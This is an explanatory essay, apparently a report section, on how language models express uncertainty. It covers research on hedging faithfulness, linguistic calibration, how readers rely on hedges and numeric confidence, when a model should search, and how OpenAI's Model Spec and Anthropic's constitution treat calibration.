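Wikidata listed about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" scores 0.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. For each model, they plotted the share of wrong claims against the share of information that the answer kept, so a smaller area under the curve means a better method. On average, the area was 21 per cent smaller with their method than with deleting uncertain claims for biographies, and 13 per cent smaller for the other questions. Their method also did better than telling a model to match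 its level of detail to its certainty as it wrote. When both kept the same amount of information, the share of wrong claims with that instruction was about 12 percentage points higher in biographies and 10 points higher in the other answers.

The biographies were of notable people, and the program that checked the claims counted anything without support in Wikipedia as wrong, so a correct birth year found only in a parish history would have counted as an error. The results are therefore good evidence that making a claim less specific is better than deleting it for well-documented subjects, but weaker evidence for someone like Tallowick. Like a penalty for errors, the method also can't catch a wrong claim when the model is highly confident in it.

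### Whether the hedges match the confidence

A hedge such as "probably" helps only if the model uses it where it is less sure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured this with the score

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

taken over the claims in a response. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to a claim from its wording alone, as estimated by another model. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict the claim. If 14 of 20 answers contradict 1823 as Tallowick's birth year, confidence is 0.3. A flat "He was born in 1823" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.3. "It may have been 1823, but I'm not sure", if readers take that to mean about 35 per cent, scores 0.95.

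The researchers tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA and on a set of questions from real users. They gave equal weight to each level of confidence, so a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57 and did not hedge at all. When the prompt asked for hedges where needed, Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70 on PopQA. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4's score on PopQA from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. The models often hedged answers they were sure of and gave uncertain answers without hedging.

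These models have long been replaced, and later work has made some progress. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 fine-tuning method by Eikema and colleagues that made models' hedges match their confidence more closely. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, even though reasoning often made them hallucinate more.

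*Linguistic calibration* instead judges a text by the forecasts readers make from it. People read a long answer and then give probabilities for answers to related questions. The text is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the answers are right. According to *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), training a model for this improved the calibration of readers' forecasts, with accuracy similar to or better than that of models fine-tuned for factuality. Collecting human forecasts throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used simulated ones and tested the finished model on people. The improvement carried over to scientific questions.

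An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. If a model always gives 1698 as the village's founding year and that year is wrong, stating it without a hedge is fully faithful but misleads readers who trust it. Yona and colleagues (2026) accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct. They argue that faithfulness is still the more achievable goal. The model's confidence that Tallowick was born in 1823 is already present in its computations, and training can teach the model to express it, whereas the truth of the date depends on facts outside the model. They call the ability to detect one's own uncertainty and act on it metacognition.

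In their view, most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, not from models getting better at recognising which facts they lack. They also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations, so that a model can give an answer it is 60 per cent sure of, with a hedge, instead of discarding it. If the confidence is calibrated, 40 in every hundred such answers will still be wrong, even though they no longer count as hallucinations, so the proposal works only as well as readers can use the hedges.

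Training such a model is also difficult. Sample answers with fixed hedges go out of date as the model learns, much like "I don't know" labels. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of using its confidence in the particular fact. It would then hedge about the real village's river, which it knows, as much as about the founding year, which it doesn't.

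### What readers do with a hedge

People rely less on hedged answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw a fictional search engine's answers, half of which were wrong, and could also look things up. For two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, included a hedge. People who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

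Random hedges improved accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the gain appeared to come from less reliance on wrong answers, which the system gave very often. With a system that was right 95 per cent of the time, the same hedges would mostly fall on right answers and could do more harm than good.

Where a model places its hedges therefore matters. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a collaborative task. When hedges appeared on every wrong turn and no others, people accepted 34 per cent of the wrong turns, compared with 59 per cent without hedges, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. But real systems cannot identify exactly which of their statements are wrong. In a second version, only 69 per cent of the hedges fell on wrong turns. Acceptance of hedged wrong turns fell from 57 to 41 per cent, which was not a significant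 change, while acceptance of hedged correct turns fell from 87 to 49 per cent.

Of every 100 hedges in the second version, 69 were on wrong turns, and people accepted about 11 fewer of those (69 × 0.158). The other 31 were on right turns, and people accepted about 12 fewer. The benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out, even though more than two-thirds of the hedges were correctly placed.

Readers also interpret hedges differently from how a model's developers might intend them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 per cent of the time, on those that began "I'm pretty confident it's" 84 per cent of the time, and never on those that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The published percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*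 (2025) cites older research in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was common rather than rare, or when its consequences were severe rather than mild.

Numbers avoid this ambiguity, but an inflated number can make people more overconfident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answers. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their accuracy rose from 62 to 70 per cent, but their confidence in their own answers rose from 69 to 85 per cent. With the answers alone, accuracy rose by 6 points and confidence by 11. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) similarly found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

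More detailed warnings do not necessarily make readers more careful, which is a problem for stating confidence claim by claim. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw a score for each word, and a fourth saw no scores. Word-level scores made people agree with the model more. Step-level scores made them check other sources less, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

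The level of detail may not explain all of this, because the three displays also differed in how they estimated uncertainty and how they looked on screen. The word-level scores came from token probabilities, and the others came from asking the model. A sentence such as "I don't know its title" might also affect readers differently from a coloured word or a percentage. Still, the experiment gives a reason to test whether claim-by-claim answers lead people to check the uncertain facts or to assume the rest needs no checking.

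### If every answer has a hedge

A common objection is that readers will learn to ignore hedges if a model uses them constantly. They would have good reason to, because a hedge on every answer gives no information about any particular one.

Selective hedges can be informative even if some are misplaced. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 25 are wrong, and hedges 20 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. A hedged answer then has a 57 per cent chance of being wrong (20/35), and an unhedged one has an 8 per cent chance (5/65). Readers can use that difference, although 5 wrong answers still carry no warning.

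A related objection is that people prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge only the uncertain detail, such as one date or one line of code. If the model is less confident about that detail than about the rest of the answer, this would make hedges less frequent and more useful. The experiments with eight questions per person are too short to measure how months of unnecessary hedges would affect readers' attention.

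### When to search

A search can supply a fact that the weights lack. It takes time and money, so a model should search when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. If p is the chance that the model is right without a search, p_s the chance with one, V the value of a right answer and C the cost of the search, the condition is

(p_s − p) × V > C.

Suppose that V is 10 and C is 1. A search is worth doing if it raises the probability of finding the oratorio's title from 0.20 to 0.70, a gain of 5, but not if it raises the probability of the church-music claim from 0.96 to 0.98, a gain of 0.2.

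The model has to estimate p from its own confidence, so Yona and colleagues argue that access to a search engine makes awareness of uncertainty more important. Without that awareness, a model searches for facts it already knows or fails to search for those it doesn't. They cite several studies in which current search agents overused their tools. For rare subjects, searching unnecessarily is less harmful than failing to search, because it only takes extra time, whereas a model confident in the wrong founding year for the village would have no reason to look it up.

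A model can also confabulate when a search returns related pages but not the answer. Suppose a search for Tallowick returns three pages: a list of Lincolnshire organists that includes his name without dates, a family history about a brewer called A. Tallowick who was born in 1831, and an auction catalogue with an unsigned score called *Jericho*. None of them gives the composer's birth year or names his oratorio. But a model could combine these details to claim that the composer was born in 1831 and wrote *Jericho*, and link to all three pages. The links would make the answer look well supported, and a reader who opened the first would find Tallowick's name there.

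Jung and Gonen warned of this risk for rare terms but did not measure how often it leads to a hallucination. Poor matches might also make the name seem familiar, which would make the model less likely to abstain. The recognition signal has this effect for names in the training text, but the experiments on that signal did not involve search results.

Yona and colleagues point out that a model with a good search engine may score well on accuracy even if it can't detect what it doesn't know, and that the problem appears only when the search fails or the results conflict. Both are most likely when the subject is thinly documented.

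The model can apply the same claim-by-claim test to its sources by checking whether a page states this fact about this person. The list of organists would support the claim that Tallowick held a post in Lincolnshire, but none of the sources would support a birth year. The model could then answer, "A list of Lincolnshire organists includes him, but I found no source for his date of birth."

### What developers ask of their models

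OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major revision of its document in February 2025. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Express uncertainty" as one of the Model Spec's headings, at the guideline level. Guidelines are defaults that the context of a conversation can override. The instructions not to lie and to avoid factual errors are at the "user" level, which is stronger than a guideline.

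In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as having "a crucial role in our training process". It emphasises honesty because people "need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us", a passage thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. It also asks Claude to be "calibrated", among other qualities.

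The benchmarks described earlier give some indirect evidence on whether models follow these written aims. GPT-5 came out after OpenAI's revision and Claude Fable 5.1 after Anthropic's constitution, yet both had high hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which fits poorly with the aims. But the scoring did not separate hedged wrong answers from unhedged ones, so the models may have expressed uncertainty that these rates don't measure.

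Anthropic's Claude models did best in the test by Şenol and colleagues, which gave credit for hedges. Claude 3 Haiku was very cautious in that test, but it dates from 2024, so the 2026 constitution cannot explain its caution. Researchers could find out whether the documents have an effect by comparing models trained with and without them and measuring how well the wording of each claim matches the model's confidence in it.
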